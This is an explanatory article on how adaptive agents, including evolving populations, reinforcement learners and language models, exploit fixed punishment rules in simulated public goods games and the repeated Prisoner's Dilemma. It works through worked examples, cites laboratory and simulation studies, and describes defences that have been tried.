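# How adaptive agents exploit fixed punishment strategies in simulations, and what defences have been tried

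## What are fixed punishment strategies and adaptive free-riders?

A fixed punishment strategy is a rule for whom an agent punishes, when and how heavily, that doesn't change in response to the behaviour it produces. An adaptive free-rider is an agent subject to such a rule that takes its share of what a group produces, contributes less than the group's norm requires, and changes its behaviour as its payoffs change. Researchers in evolutionary biology, economics and artificial intelligence simulate the two together. Punishment is a leading explanation for how self-interested agents maintain cooperation, and many standard models keep the punishers' rule constant. An agent that learns the rule may then find a way to increase its payoff without being punished.

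### The public goods game

The usual setting is the public goods game, which Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, describe as the most common experiment on cooperation in groups. Each member of a group receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a fixed factor, and every member gets an equal share of the result, including those who put in nothing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a study of language models playing this game, give the payoff of agent i. With r for the multiplier, it reads:

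πᵢ = (e − cᵢ) + r(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

Here e is the endowment, cᵢ is what agent i contributes and N is the number of agents.

In a game with five agents, each has an endowment of 10, and contributions to a shared pool are multiplied by 3 and split equally. If all five contribute everything, the pool of 50 becomes 150 and each agent receives 30. If nobody contributes, each keeps its 10. If one agent withholds its endowment while the other four contribute everything, the pool of 40 becomes 120 and each agent receives 24. The free-rider also keeps its 10, so it ends with 34.

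Each unit an agent puts in the pool becomes three units split five ways, so the agent gets 0.6 back. Withholding a unit gains it 0.4, and withholding the whole endowment gains it 4. This gain is the same whatever the others do, so contributing nothing is always the best response (the behaviour that earns an agent the most, given what the others do). If all five contribute nothing, they end with 10 each, instead of the 30 each they would have if all contributed everything. *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* (Hintze and Adami, 2012) states that the dilemma exists only while the multiplier is between 1 and the group size. With a multiplier above 5 in this example, a contributor would get back more than it put in, so it would have no reason to withhold.

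People do not play this way, at least at first. In Perc and colleagues' summary of the experiments, contributions in one-off games average around half the endowment, and they decline when the same game repeats. When players can punish each other, contributions rise over time instead. They are already higher in the first round, before anyone has been fined, so the expectation of a penalty accounts for some of the increase.

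### When punishment deters

Peer punishment adds a second stage, in which agents see the contributions and may then pay to reduce another agent's payoff. In the game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, each token spent on punishment removes three from the target. The same rate applies to the five agents here, so each punisher spends 1 token and the free-rider loses 3 for each punisher.

An agent that withholds w units gains w(1 − r/N). Let F(w) be the punishment formula, meaning the function that turns a shortfall of w into a fine, and let p be the chance that the fine arrives. Withholding stops paying when

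p · F(w) > w(1 − r/N)

This is the deterrence condition, and for the five agents its right-hand side is 0.4w, so the expected fine for withholding everything has to exceed 4. One punisher imposes a fine of 3, which leaves the free-rider with 31, more than the 30 it would earn by contributing. Two punishers impose a total fine of 6 and leave the free-rider with 28. If each punisher notices the shortfall only half the time, two impose an expected fine of 3 and three impose 4.5, so three punishers are needed to deter free-riding.

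Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game*, derived the same condition for a large population that plays in random groups. In their game, each player contributes either one unit or nothing. A free-rider loses β if every co-player punishes it, and βρ if only a share ρ of them do. Contributing earns more than free-riding when r > N(1 − βρ), where r is the multiplier and N is the group size. With a multiplier of 3 and a group of five, βρ must exceed 0.4, the same figure as before.

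The inequality has to hold at every w, because a formula can punish total withholding heavily and still leave a small shortfall profitable. It also assumes that contributors are not punished. Some agents practise antisocial punishment, which is punishment of those who comply with the norm. Perc and colleagues note that this can stop sanctions from deterring anyone, since contributing no longer protects an agent from punishment. Deterrence therefore depends on how much the expected fine for withholding exceeds the expected fine for complying.

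### Who pays for enforcement

In the earlier case with two punishers and one free-rider, the free-rider has 28. Each punisher has 23, having spent 1 of its 24 on punishing. The other two contributors keep their full 24 and still benefit from any discipline the fines produce. This is second-order free-riding, which means contributing to the common good but leaving the cost of punishing to others. Salahshour (2020) points out in *The evolution of punishing institutions* that costly punishment is itself altruistic, so its evolution faces the same problem it was supposed to solve.

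Enforcement becomes scarce both when free-riders are common and when they are rare. In the second case, punishers have almost nobody to punish and earn the same as contributors who never punish, so nothing maintains the readiness to punish. In their 2010 paper, Hintze and Adami describe how the gene for punishing then drifts at random, so that the share of punishers can fall until the deterrence condition fails and free-riders come back.

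When free-riders are common, the trouble is the bill. Suppose every contributor punishes, and let x be the share of free-riders in a large population that forms random groups of five. A contributor gives up the 4 it could have gained by withholding, and pays on average 4x to punish the free-riders it meets. A free-rider pays on average 12(1 − x) in fines. Contributors come out ahead by

12(1 − x) − 4 − 4x = 8 − 16x

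which is positive only while free-riders make up less than half of the population. (This is the 2012 calculation of Hintze and Adami with the numbers of the five-agent example put in.) A few punishers in a population of free-riders lose money and die out, however well their rule would work if everyone followed it.

The 2010 simulations give limited support for this. At a multiplier of 3, free-riding prevailed across the whole tested range of costs and fines, even when fines were large enough that punishment by 40 per cent of agents would have met the deterrence condition. Each of these settings was run only twice. At a multiplier of 4, with low-cost, effective punishment, agents contributed about 80 per cent of the time, but the average probability of punishing never rose above one half.

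*Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) argues that punishment is likely to fail if it costs more than it takes from the offender, even when every contributor pays its share of that cost and there is no second-order free-riding.

### What goes into a punishment strategy

To simulate a strategy of punishing free-riders, a researcher has to specify several things. The first is the punisher's observational capacity, meaning which agents and acts it can see, how often and how accurately. In the standard model that Perc and colleagues review, players sit on a grid in overlapping groups of five, and every punisher sees every free-rider in its group without error. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues show their agents everyone's contributions but shuffle the other agents' identifiers each round, so a punisher can react to a low contribution but cannot track the offender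 from one round to the next.

A punishment strategy also needs a formula for the fine. In the standard model, each punisher imposes a flat fine on anyone who fails to contribute. A designer could instead scale the fine to the shortfall, or apply it with some probability, as Hintze and Adami do. The rule may depend only on the current round, or it may use a record of past rounds to punish a second offence more harshly than a first.

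A punishment strategy can be treated as fixed if the same record draws the same penalty, or the same odds of one, early and late in the simulation. A fine that grows with each repeat offence can still be fixed in this sense, because the amount changes but the rule behind it may not. The standard models meet this test, since Perc and colleagues say that the fine and the cost in them do not change "once set". They contrast these models with self-organised punishment, in which contributors raise their fines whenever free-riding spreads to a new agent and let them decay when it does not. The penalty for the same act then depends on how free-riders have recently fared. The rule for adjusting the fines is itself unchanging, however, so an agent that worked it out could try to exploit it.

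### Three ways to adapt

Selection with mutation is the oldest method. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, describe its most popular form, the Moran process. The simulation picks one agent, with a probability that rises with its payoff, and copies its strategy to a randomly chosen agent. Occasionally, that agent gets a random strategy instead. The population changes because strategies with higher payoffs are copied more often, not because individual agents learn.

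This process can only produce strategies that the modeller's encoding can represent. In Hintze and Adami's simulations, each of 1,024 agents has two numbers, its probability of contributing and its probability of punishing, and a mutation replaces one of them with a random value. An agent can evolve to contribute three times in ten, but not to contribute three units out of ten or to contribute only when a punisher is nearby, because the two numbers cannot represent those strategies.

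García and Traulsen show that the success of punishment depends on which strategies a model allows. Their game has five players and a multiplier of 3, and agents may also sit out for a safe payoff. With four strategies, only contributors can punish and only free-riders can be fined, and punishers become the most common type in the long run. When every type can punish every other, which makes 24 strategies, cooperation collapses. With an intermediate set of nine, in which agents who sit out neither give nor receive fines, punishers again become the most common type under strong selection. So if no strategy gets around a punishment rule in an evolutionary model, the reason may be that the model left out the strategies that could.

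In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. García and Traulsen explain that the usual methods assume a stationary environment, where the same action in the same situation keeps having the same consequences. That assumption fails when several agents learn at once, but it holds when a single agent learns among punishers that follow a fixed rule. The agent can then learn which actions go unpunished as it would learn any other task.

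Learners of this kind can find behaviour that nobody listed in advance, particularly in simulated worlds where they build each strategy out of small movements. But they learn only from what they happen to try. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that the chance of discovering a useful behaviour falls as the behaviour becomes more complex, and falls much further when two or more agents have to discover it together. The outcome also depends on settings of the learning algorithm that are unrelated to the game. A learner may therefore end up complying because the rule is sound or because it never tried the move that beats it.

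Language models adapt by using the information in their prompts. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave GPT-4o, the o1 series and other models of that generation the rules of the game, their own last five rounds and anonymised data on the other agents, then asked for a decision with reasons. Such an agent can in principle deduce a loophole from the rules without ever paying a fine. But its network does not change during the game, so it keeps what it works out only while that remains in the prompt, and it cannot detect a pattern longer than five rounds. The prompts set no goal, so a model that does not commit a profitable violation may have missed it or may not be trying to maximise its payoff.

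Leibo and colleagues use the term "adaptive unit" for both evolving species and learning agents, reasoning that many of the same principles govern both. The five-agent example gives some reason to be careful about treating the two alike. Two punishers deter a learner that compares its own options, since it would earn 28 by free-riding and 30 by contributing. But if agents instead copy whoever earned most in their group, free-riding spreads despite the same fines, because the free-rider's 28 is more than the 24 or 23 that the others earn. Copying favours contributors only if all four of the others punish, which leaves the free-rider with 22 and each of them with 23.

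### Arms race, single exploit or cycle

Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), described how an adaptation in one lineage, such as predators, changes the selection pressure on another, such as prey, which then evolves a counter-adaptation. If this happens reciprocally, runaway escalation may result. In an arms race over punishment, each side's adaptation makes a further adaptation by the other side advantageous. Free-riders find a gap in the punishment strategy, punishers close it, and free-riders then benefit from finding a new way to evade punishment.

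In a single exploit, free-riders find a gap in the punishment rule and keep using it. Little else can happen when the punishers' rule is fixed, although selection may still change how many punishers there are. A longer sequence of exploits and responses needs punishers that adapt too, as in Robert Axelrod's norms game, where the readiness to cheat and the readiness to punish evolve together. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), which trained attackers and defenders against each other by reinforcement learning, reports that when one side stopped adapting, the other's strategic development soon stalled.

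Cycles are harder to tell from arms races. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) describes a cycle of four strategies that can easily be applied to punishers and free-riders. Punishers inspect early rounds, so free-riders withhold in late ones. Punishers then inspect late rounds, so free-riders withhold in early ones. Punishers return to inspecting early rounds, and the cycle starts again. Each change helps against the opponent's current strategy, but neither side makes a lasting gain. Simione and Nolfi call this local progress, meaning improvement against current opponents only, and report that it was the most common outcome of earlier experiments with competing populations. Historical progress also includes improvement against past opponents, and global progress extends to opponents not yet met.

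Payoffs over time can't show which of these is happening. They stay flat if both sides improve at the same rate or if neither improves, and a rise in contributions could mean either that punishers have got better or that free-riders have got worse. A more direct test is to match late free-riders with early punishers, and early free-riders with late punishers. Biologists call this a time-shift experiment, and *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution*, a study of hosts and parasites, describes it as the most direct way to tell an arms race from cyclic change. In an arms race between bacteria and the viruses that infect them, according to the review *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, each new mutation builds on earlier ones and the range of attack or resistance widens. If punishers and free-riders are in an arms race, late punishers should likewise still catch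 the old evasions. In the inspection cycle, however, a punisher that has switched to checking late rounds misses the early withholding that its predecessors caught.

By that standard, some claims of an arms race are premature. *Co-Evolving Complexity* treats the rise and fall of its defenders' survival time as the hallmark of an arms race, but a repeating cycle would produce the same pattern. In a cycle, one side would also stall when the other stops.

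A real arms race can also end, either because the two sides reach a stable balance, because one drives the other extinct, or because the burden of extreme traits forces a retreat (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014, *Running with the Red Queen*). In one laboratory experiment with bacteria and a virus, a long escalation gave way to fluctuation as the burden of resistance grew. Punishers that lose some of their payoff with every inspection and every fine may well reach a similar limit.

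## How can an agent profit from knowing the punishment rule?

An agent profits from a punishment rule by finding the act whose gain most exceeds the expected fine. If neither the rule nor the other agents' behaviour changes, the most profitable act stays the same. The agent can then find it by trial and error, without knowing that anyone is punishing it.

In the five-agent example, suppose the other four contribute their whole endowment of 10. The learner's payoff from contributing c is

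34 − 0.4c − F(c)

where F(c) is the total fine for that contribution. A simple learner tries each whole number from 0 to 10, notes what it earned and then repeats the best. If fines are certain, this takes eleven rounds. If the other four contributed less, the 34 would shrink but the ranking of the learner's options would not change, unless the fine depends on how the agents compare with one another.

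Fixed punishers give a learner the stationary environment that standard methods assume. According to *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the learner then needs only ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) extends this to opponents that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. The paper *AWESOME* proves that its algorithm of the same name converges to a best response with probability 1 if all other players keep to fixed strategies from some round onwards, even if they were still learning earlier.

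The players in that proof choose their actions independently of the learner, but punishers react to what the learner does. If they react within the same round, the learner can treat the reaction as part of the payoff, as in F(c) here. If their reaction depends on earlier rounds, the learner has to keep track of whatever the punishers remember. Otherwise, the same action will seem to earn different amounts for no reason.

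### Fines below a threshold

Suppose each of the other four fines the learner 1.5 for contributing less than 5, whatever the size of the shortfall. The total fine is 6, and the learner's options look like this:

| Contribution | Total fine | Payoff | Compared with contributing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 28 | −2 |
| 4 | 6 | 26.4 | −3.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 32 | +2 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The fine deters total free-riding, but a learner that tries every contribution level settles at exactly 5 and keeps the other half of its endowment. A learner that changes its contribution by one unit at a time may not reach 5. If it starts at 10, it earns another 0.4 for each unit it holds back until it reaches 5, where it stops. If it starts at 3, holding back more also raises its earnings, because the fine is the same at 3 as at 0. It ends up contributing nothing and earning 28, and it would have to raise its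 contribution by several units at once to discover that 5 earns more.

Kamijo, Nihonsugi and colleagues (2011), in *Sustaining cooperation in social dilemmas*, proved the general result for a central authority that imposes a flat fine P on everyone who contributes less than a threshold s. Let β be what an agent gets back from each unit it contributes, which is 0.6 in the five-agent example. The best response is to contribute exactly s if

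s < P / (1 − β)

and nothing if s is above that limit. This holds whatever the other agents contribute. With a total fine of 6 the limit is 15, so the punishers could have demanded all 10 units and got them. They lose 5 units because they set the threshold too low, and a heavier fine would not help. With a total fine of 3, the limit falls to 7.5. Punishers who demand 7 units then get 7, and punishers who demand 8 get none.

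Kamijo and colleagues also tested the rule on students, who knew it from the start. In groups of four, they could each contribute up to 24 points in each of 15 rounds. Each point contributed returned 0.35 to the contributor and the fine was 12, so complying was worthwhile only up to a threshold of about 18.5. With a threshold of 12, contributions averaged 12.5, almost exactly the best response. With a threshold of 24, they averaged 6.6 and fell over time. A threshold of 18 should have worked, but contributions averaged only 15.9 and also declined. Four of the eight groups kept to that threshold and the rest gave much less. At 18, a player lost 11.7 points by complying and 12 by being fined, so ignoring the rule left them only 0.3 points a round worse off. People may need a wider margin than a learner that calculates exactly.

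### Fines in proportion to the shortfall

A proportional fine has no threshold to aim for. If each of the four punishers fines f for every missing unit, the learner gains 0.4 and loses 4f on each unit it holds back. It does best to contribute everything if f is above 0.1 and nothing if f is below 0.1. Holding back all 10 units loses it 0.4 at f = 0.11 and gains it 0.4 at f = 0.09. The learner needs very little information to exploit a weak proportional fine, because one small change in its contribution shows which direction raises its payoff, and that direction is the same at every contribution level.

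Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) derived the same figure of 0.1 in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, for a game with five agents and a multiplier of 3 where each agent contributes everything or nothing. Their agents, which adapt how they punish, cooperated fully in training at 0.3 and above, but at 0.2 they did so only when punishing reduced the punisher's own payoff slightly.

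A proportional fine just above the minimum works only if every punisher takes part. At f = 0.12, four punishers together take 0.48 for each unit the learner withholds, which is enough to make it contribute everything. If one of them stops, the fine drops to 0.36 and the learner contributes nothing.

Designers may prefer a formula that is lenient on small offences and harsh on large ones, but agents can exploit this too. Suppose the total fine is 0.06w², where w is the shortfall. The fine for withholding everything is still 6, as it was under the threshold rule, but a learner that withholds 3 units gains 1.2 and is fined only 0.54. The learner has to try small and medium shortfalls to discover this, since testing only total free-riding would suggest that the rule is sound.

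### Punishing only the lowest contributor

Andreoni and Gee (2012), in *Gun for hire*, proposed a central punisher that fines only whoever contributes least. They compare it to a police officer who stops the fastest car on the road, so that a driver only has to be the second fastest to escape a ticket. The "hired gun", as they call it, sets the fine just high enough for the lowest contributor to wish it had been the second lowest. If z is the lowest contribution and y the next one above it, measured in units of the endowment, the fine is:

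- y − z + 1 for the lowest contributor, or for each of them if several tie at z while others give more
- 1 for everyone if all contribute the same amount but less than the full endowment
- 0 for everyone if all contribute everything

The learner's best response is to contribute one unit more than the lowest of the others. Suppose all five agents contribute 6 and each pays a fine of 1. An agent that moves up to 7 gives up 0.4 and escapes the fine, while the other four now pay 2 each, so they have reason to move to 7 as well. Once all five are tied at 7, each pays 1 again, and the process repeats until all contribute 10. From any lower set of contributions, at least one agent gains by giving more. Andreoni and Gee derive full contribution by a similar argument, in which nobody should choose the lowest permitted level, so nobody should choose the level above it, and so on to the top.

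The climb depends on the lowest contributor responding to its fines. Suppose one agent always contributes 0 and three always contribute 10. The learner's best response is to contribute 1, which earns it 27.6 with no fine, compared with 24 for contributing 10. This also cuts the low contributor's fine from 11 to 2, because the fine depends on the gap between the two agents' contributions. If the three full contributors were learners too, they would also contribute 1, and the group would lose nearly everything the pool could have produced.

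The proofs of Kamijo and colleagues include this step for a rule with a flat fine. When one agent contributes 0, the others do best by contributing 1, but the agent at 0 then gains by moving to 2, so the others lose their shelter. In the hired gun example, the low contributor would also escape its fine by contributing 2, but it may never get there if it explores one unit at a time. At 1 it would tie with the learner for the lowest contribution. The next contribution above them would be 10, so its fine would rise from 2 to 10. It would therefore return to 0, and the learner would keep its shelter.

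To exploit the hired gun, a learner has to predict the lowest contribution among the others in the coming round. Last round's figure is enough if the others don't change their contributions, but if they are all raising them, it will be too low and the learner may become the lowest contributor.

The mechanism has worked well on people. Andreoni and Gee had 48 participants play in groups of four with 5 tokens each. Contributions averaged 1.56 tokens in ten rounds without punishment and 4.57 in ten rounds with the hired gun. Participants might have found the right contribution easily because they had only six to choose from, so *Firing the Right Bullets* (Liu, Riyanto and Zhang, 2019) raised the number to 21. Contributions still averaged more than 90 per cent of the endowment. As in the Kamijo experiment, the participants knew the rule in advance.

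Liu and colleagues also analysed the formula and found that, without the fine for ties, any common level of contribution is stable. All five agents in the example could contribute nothing, pay no fine and have no reason to change. To prevent this, the fine for a tie must exceed what an agent saves by holding back one unit, which is 0.4 here. Agents can exploit this gap only if the whole group settles on the same low contribution. People rarely did, tying below full contribution only 0.9 per cent of the time. Average contributions stayed high, perhaps because they were high to begin with.

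Removing the extra unit from the lowest contributor's fine did more damage, even though full contribution was still the only equilibrium in theory. Contributions declined over the rounds, both in the laboratory and when Liu and colleagues simulated the game with an evolutionary learning algorithm. They suggest that players could not easily find the best move because it lay in too narrow a range. Another possible reason is that the lowest contributor now earns as much as the second lowest. An agent that compares its own options would still give more, since each extra unit costs 0.4 and cuts the fine by 1, but one that compares its earnings with its neighbours' would see no reason to.

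Suppose instead that a central punisher demands the full 10 and fines only the lowest contributor, always by 3. Contributions climb as before until everyone gives 7. Giving 8 would cost an agent 3.2, which is more than the fine, so it does better to drop to 0 and pay the fine. The others can then fall back to 1, the agent at 0 moves to 2, and the climb starts again.

Kamijo and colleagues proved that no fixed set of contributions is stable in such a case. In the equilibrium they derived, agents choose at random, and with the numbers from the five-agent example, the average contribution is about 5.5. If the punisher instead fined every violator 3, the best response would be to contribute nothing. Letting most offenders go can therefore produce higher contributions than fining them all, provided that the fine is too weak to deter. Their experiment showed the same effect at the unreachable threshold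 of 24, where students contributed 14.6 on average when only the lowest contributor was fined, against 6.6 when every violator was. The punisher imposed 102 fines under the first rule and 330 under the second. At a threshold of 12 the two rules did equally well, and at 18 the average contribution was lower when only the lowest contributor was fined.

### Uncertain detection

Suppose the four punishers together fine an agent 6 for any shortfall, but notice it only with probability p. An agent that withholds everything gains 4 and loses an average of 6p in fines, so withholding is profitable if p is below two thirds. Kamijo and colleagues trace this comparison of the gain with the expected penalty to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime.

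Withholding one unit gains the learner 0.4, so a flat fine of 6 deters it once the probability of detection, p, exceeds one in fifteen. Deterring the learner from withholding all ten units requires p above two thirds, and below that level it does best by withholding everything. At p = 0.5, for example, it loses 2.6 on average by withholding one unit and gains 1 by withholding all ten. If the fine were instead 0.6 for each missing unit, p would have to exceed two thirds to deter any shortfall, whatever its size.

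The learner doesn't have to know p, but it has to violate the rule often enough to estimate what violations earn. At p = 0.7, if all four punishers notice or miss a violation together, withholding everything either gains 4 or loses 2, for an average loss of 0.2. Because single results vary so much, the learner would have to withhold everything in about 190 rounds before the standard error of its estimate fell to 0.2. If each punisher noticed independently, the fines would vary less and about 50 rounds would be enough.

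Luck can mislead a learning agent in either direction. When the chance of a fine is p = 0.6, withholding gains 0.4 on average, but 36 per cent of learners would be fined on both of their first two attempts. The rule would appear to have deterred any learner that gave up at that point. At p = 0.7, 30 per cent would escape the fine on their first attempt.

An average detection rate above two thirds does not ensure compliance if the learner can tell when detection is weak. If punishers notice every violation in even rounds and 40 per cent in odd rounds, the average is 70 per cent. A learner that cannot tell the rounds apart does best to comply, but one that can will withhold in odd rounds only and gain 1.6 each time. Detection therefore has to exceed two thirds in every situation the learner can recognise, including those it creates by disguising what it does. These results are calculated, and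 the experiments on the hired gun and on thresholds do not test them, because punishment in those experiments was certain for anyone the rule covered.

### A limited memory

Many punishers treat repeat offenders more harshly, so they have to remember past violations. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues give a fixed formula for this in *Efficient Norm Emergence through Experiential Dynamic Punishment*. The punisher looks at a window of recent interactions, takes the share in which the offender violated the norm, and multiplies it by the number of violations and by a basic unit of punishment.

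Suppose each punisher in the five-agent example remembers the last five rounds, including the current one, and uses a unit of 2.5. Each of the four punishers fines an agent with d violations in that window (d/5) × d × 2.5, so the total fine is 2d². An isolated violation costs 2, a second within five rounds costs 8 and a third costs 18. Withholding everything gains 4, so an isolated violation nets 2 and every repetition within the window loses money. The learner does best to withhold once every five rounds, when its previous violation has just left the window. It then avoids the higher fines for repetition and gains 0.4 a round on average.

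Lengthening the window to ten rounds, with the same unit, reduces the learner's average gain only from 0.4 to 0.3 a round. The total fine is then d². The learner has to wait ten rounds between violations, but it is fined only 1 for each because a single offence makes up a smaller share of the record. A fine of more than 4 for the first offence would make violations unprofitable. With a window of five rounds, that requires a unit above 5, and the total fine for an agent that withholds in all five rounds then exceeds 100.

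To time its violations, the learner has to keep its own copy of the record. If it chooses only between withholding everything and contributing everything, its last four rounds can form 16 different histories, so it has to learn the value of 32 combinations of history and act. If it could choose among eleven levels of contribution, there would be 14,641 histories. A learner that ignores history and withholds with a constant probability does best when that probability is about 4 per cent, but it then gains only 0.04 a round, a tenth of what it would gain by timing its violations.

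The agents in Mahmoud and colleagues' simulations are restricted in this way. They can adjust how likely they are to violate the norm but cannot choose when to do it. Violations became rare, but this does not show that the formula would withstand an agent that could count rounds. The gain from timing is derived, and they did not observe it.

An agent can also exploit a delay between offence and fine. If fines arrive one round late and the agent knows which round is the last, it can offend in that round without being fined.

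### Rules that leave no profitable gap

Some fixed rules make full contribution the best response. If each of the four punishers sees every shortfall and immediately fines it 1.5, whatever its size, the learner ends up 2 worse off by withholding everything and even worse off by withholding only part. Knowing the rule then gains it nothing. Three punishers would be enough, since their fines would total 4.5 and withholding everything gains only 4. A proportional fine of 0.15 per missing unit from each punisher would also work with three punishers, and it never takes more from an offender than the flat fine does.

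A rule generally leaves no gap to exploit if it meets the deterrence condition for every shortfall in every situation the learner can recognise, counting any effect on later fines. A learner may still comply for a long time with a rule that fails this test, if the gap is small or hard to reach by gradual changes. The same test applies to a mixture of punishers with different thresholds, though the calculation differs, as long as the mixture stays the same.

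The test covers only what an agent contributes, so it does not rule out second-order free-riding, in which an agent leaves the punishing to others. Of the rules here, only the one in Mahmoud and colleagues' model, which includes metapunishment, penalises an agent for failing to punish. At the usual rate, a punisher saves 0.5 by not imposing its fine of 1.5. The flat rule still works if one of the four punishers does this, but if two do, the total fine falls to 3 and an agent can again profit by withholding its whole endowment.

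## Do reinforcement learners comply with fixed punishers or exploit them?

Reinforcement learners have both complied with fixed punishers and exploited them, depending mostly on whether breaking the rule earned them more reward. The evidence is thin. Two studies from 2018 trained learners against opponents with fixed strategies, but only in two-player games. A much fuller study of punishment among reinforcement learners, from 2025, let the punishers learn too.

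### Tit-for-tat and a strategy called Sneaky

*Learning through probing* (Anastassacos and Musolesi, 2018) used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which works like a public goods game with two players and two options. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The game has no separate fine, so a player punishes by defecting in later rounds.

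In the paper, deep Q-learning agents, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each move, trained against five fixed strategies in matches of 100 rounds. The agents could see the last four moves of both players. Two variants faced the same opponents: Hyper-Q, which adds a network that predicts the opponent's next move, and the method the paper is named after, which adjusts rewards for how the opponent's behaviour changes in response to the learner.

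Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. A learner that defects once against it and then cooperates earns 5 points over the two rounds, while cooperating in both earns 6. Against it, all three learners averaged 300 points, the score for 100 rounds of mutual cooperation. They also averaged 300 against two strategies that respond to a defection by defecting for several rounds.

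An agent playing the strategy called Sneaky defects if the learner has cooperated three times in a row or has defected more often than it has cooperated. A learner that always cooperated would earn almost nothing after the first three rounds, but one that alternates between the two moves, starting with cooperation, never triggers either condition and earns 400. Hyper-Q averaged exactly 400, ordinary Q-learning 391.6 and learning through probing 384.9. These scores suggest that the learners found the highest rate of defection that went unpunished, much like the agent in the five-agent example that contributes exactly the threshold amount.

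They did less well against Prober, which opens with a fixed sequence of moves and then either plays tit-for-tat or defects for the rest of the match, depending on how the learner responds. Hyper-Q averaged 305, but ordinary Q-learning averaged only 166.7 and learning through probing 154.5, so these two mostly missed a much better response. The opening moves decide the whole match, and a learner that remembers only the last four rounds soon loses that information. Hyper-Q had the same limit, though, so its predictions of the opponent's moves must have helped.

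In a second experiment, Anastassacos and Musolesi randomly paired two Q-learners with each other and with some fixed agents for 20-round matches. When the learners had only each other to play, both learned to defect. When the population included two tit-for-tat agents, each learner played two thirds of its matches against a fixed punisher, and both learners cooperated consistently. With a Sneaky agent instead, one learner mostly defected, while the other kept cooperating some of the time and earned very little.

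Adding a strategy called Punisher, which defects for longer against opponents with a worse record, did not produce cooperation either, although learners had cooperated fully with it in separate matches. Anastassacos and Musolesi attribute the difference to less consistent punishment and to a second learner exploring at the same time. A rule that deters a learner in separate matches may therefore fail when the learner spends much of its time with agents that don't enforce it.

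### A punisher that measures the partner's gain

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a punisher can tell immediately which move is a defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, wanted an agent that could punish in games where moves aren't labelled as cooperation or defection. Their main test was Coins, a game in which two players move around a 25-square board and collect coins of two colours. A player earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

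Their agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT, starts from two policies that it has learned in advance by playing against a copy of itself. One maximises the two players' combined score and the other is selfish. It then plays as follows:

1. When the partner departs from the cooperative policy, amTFT simulates the game with and without that move. The difference in the partner's score is the partner's gain.
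2. It adds this gain to a running total.
3. Once the total passes a threshold T, it plays selfishly for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
4. It then resets the total to zero and cooperates again.

The third step builds the deterrence condition into the agent. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that if amTFT's estimates are exact, even a partner that knows everything about the game does best by cooperating whenever amTFT does. The proof requires that the partner can lose more from the loss of cooperation than it could gain from any single move.

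"Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning" tested whether a selfish learner could exploit a fixed strategy by training it against partners whose strategies did not change. The learner exploited a partner that always cooperated, and it learned to grab every coin when its partner also grabbed every coin. Against amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat), it learned to cooperate. Cooperating with amTFT also earned more points in a separate tournament, where the cooperative policy averaged 65 against it and the selfish policy 32. Against an unconditional cooperator, the selfish policy averaged 109 and the cooperative one 68.

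Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried a stricter agent, which defects for the rest of the game after any departure from its own version of the cooperative move. Two such agents averaged 2 points each, compared with 63 for two amTFT agents, because harmless differences in play set off the punishment. amTFT's threshold T prevents this, but it also lets the partner gain up to T without being punished. The partner can do this only once in a game because the running total doesn't expire, whereas violations drop out of the five-round record in Mahmoud and colleagues' formula.

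Lerer and Peysakhovich note that raising T weakens the partner's incentive to cooperate, but they did not vary T in their training test. They tried to repeat the test in a modified version of the video game Pong but failed. Punishment there could deter only a learner that gave considerable weight to later rewards, and their training algorithm was unstable with that much weight. The evidence that learners comply with amTFT therefore comes only from Coins.

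### When the punishers learn too

In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) let the agents decide whether to punish. Five deep Q-learners played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, with separate networks for playing, punishing and, in some conditions, choosing a partner. Each run lasted 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated every experiment 20 times.

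Under direct punishment, each player decides after every round whether to punish its partner. Under third-party punishment, two agents from outside the game each decide whether to punish one of the players. Punishing takes 3 points from the target and 10 from the punisher, so the environment rewards agents that punish defectors. With a reward of 7, the punisher lost 3 points overall, no population learned to punish, and all ended in defection. With a reward of 12, the punisher gained 2 points, and every population learned to cooperate.

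Each agent also had a public reputation, which rose by 1 when it cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector, and fell by 1 when it defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator. Where agents could choose their partners by reputation, those that others favoured played more often. This benefit did not make up for the 3 points that punishers lost under the smaller reward, though in principle it could have. A subsidy from outside the group solved second-order free-riding, which reputation and partner choice had failed to do. Agents could not exploit the subsidy by defecting and punishing each other, since each would gain 2 and lose 3.

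With the larger reward, the three arrangements compared as follows:

| Who could punish | Final cooperation | Punishment of cooperators | Final total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner | Lowest | Common early, then disappeared | Highest |
| Outside agents | Higher | Less common early, but persisted | Lower |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Persisted | Lowest |

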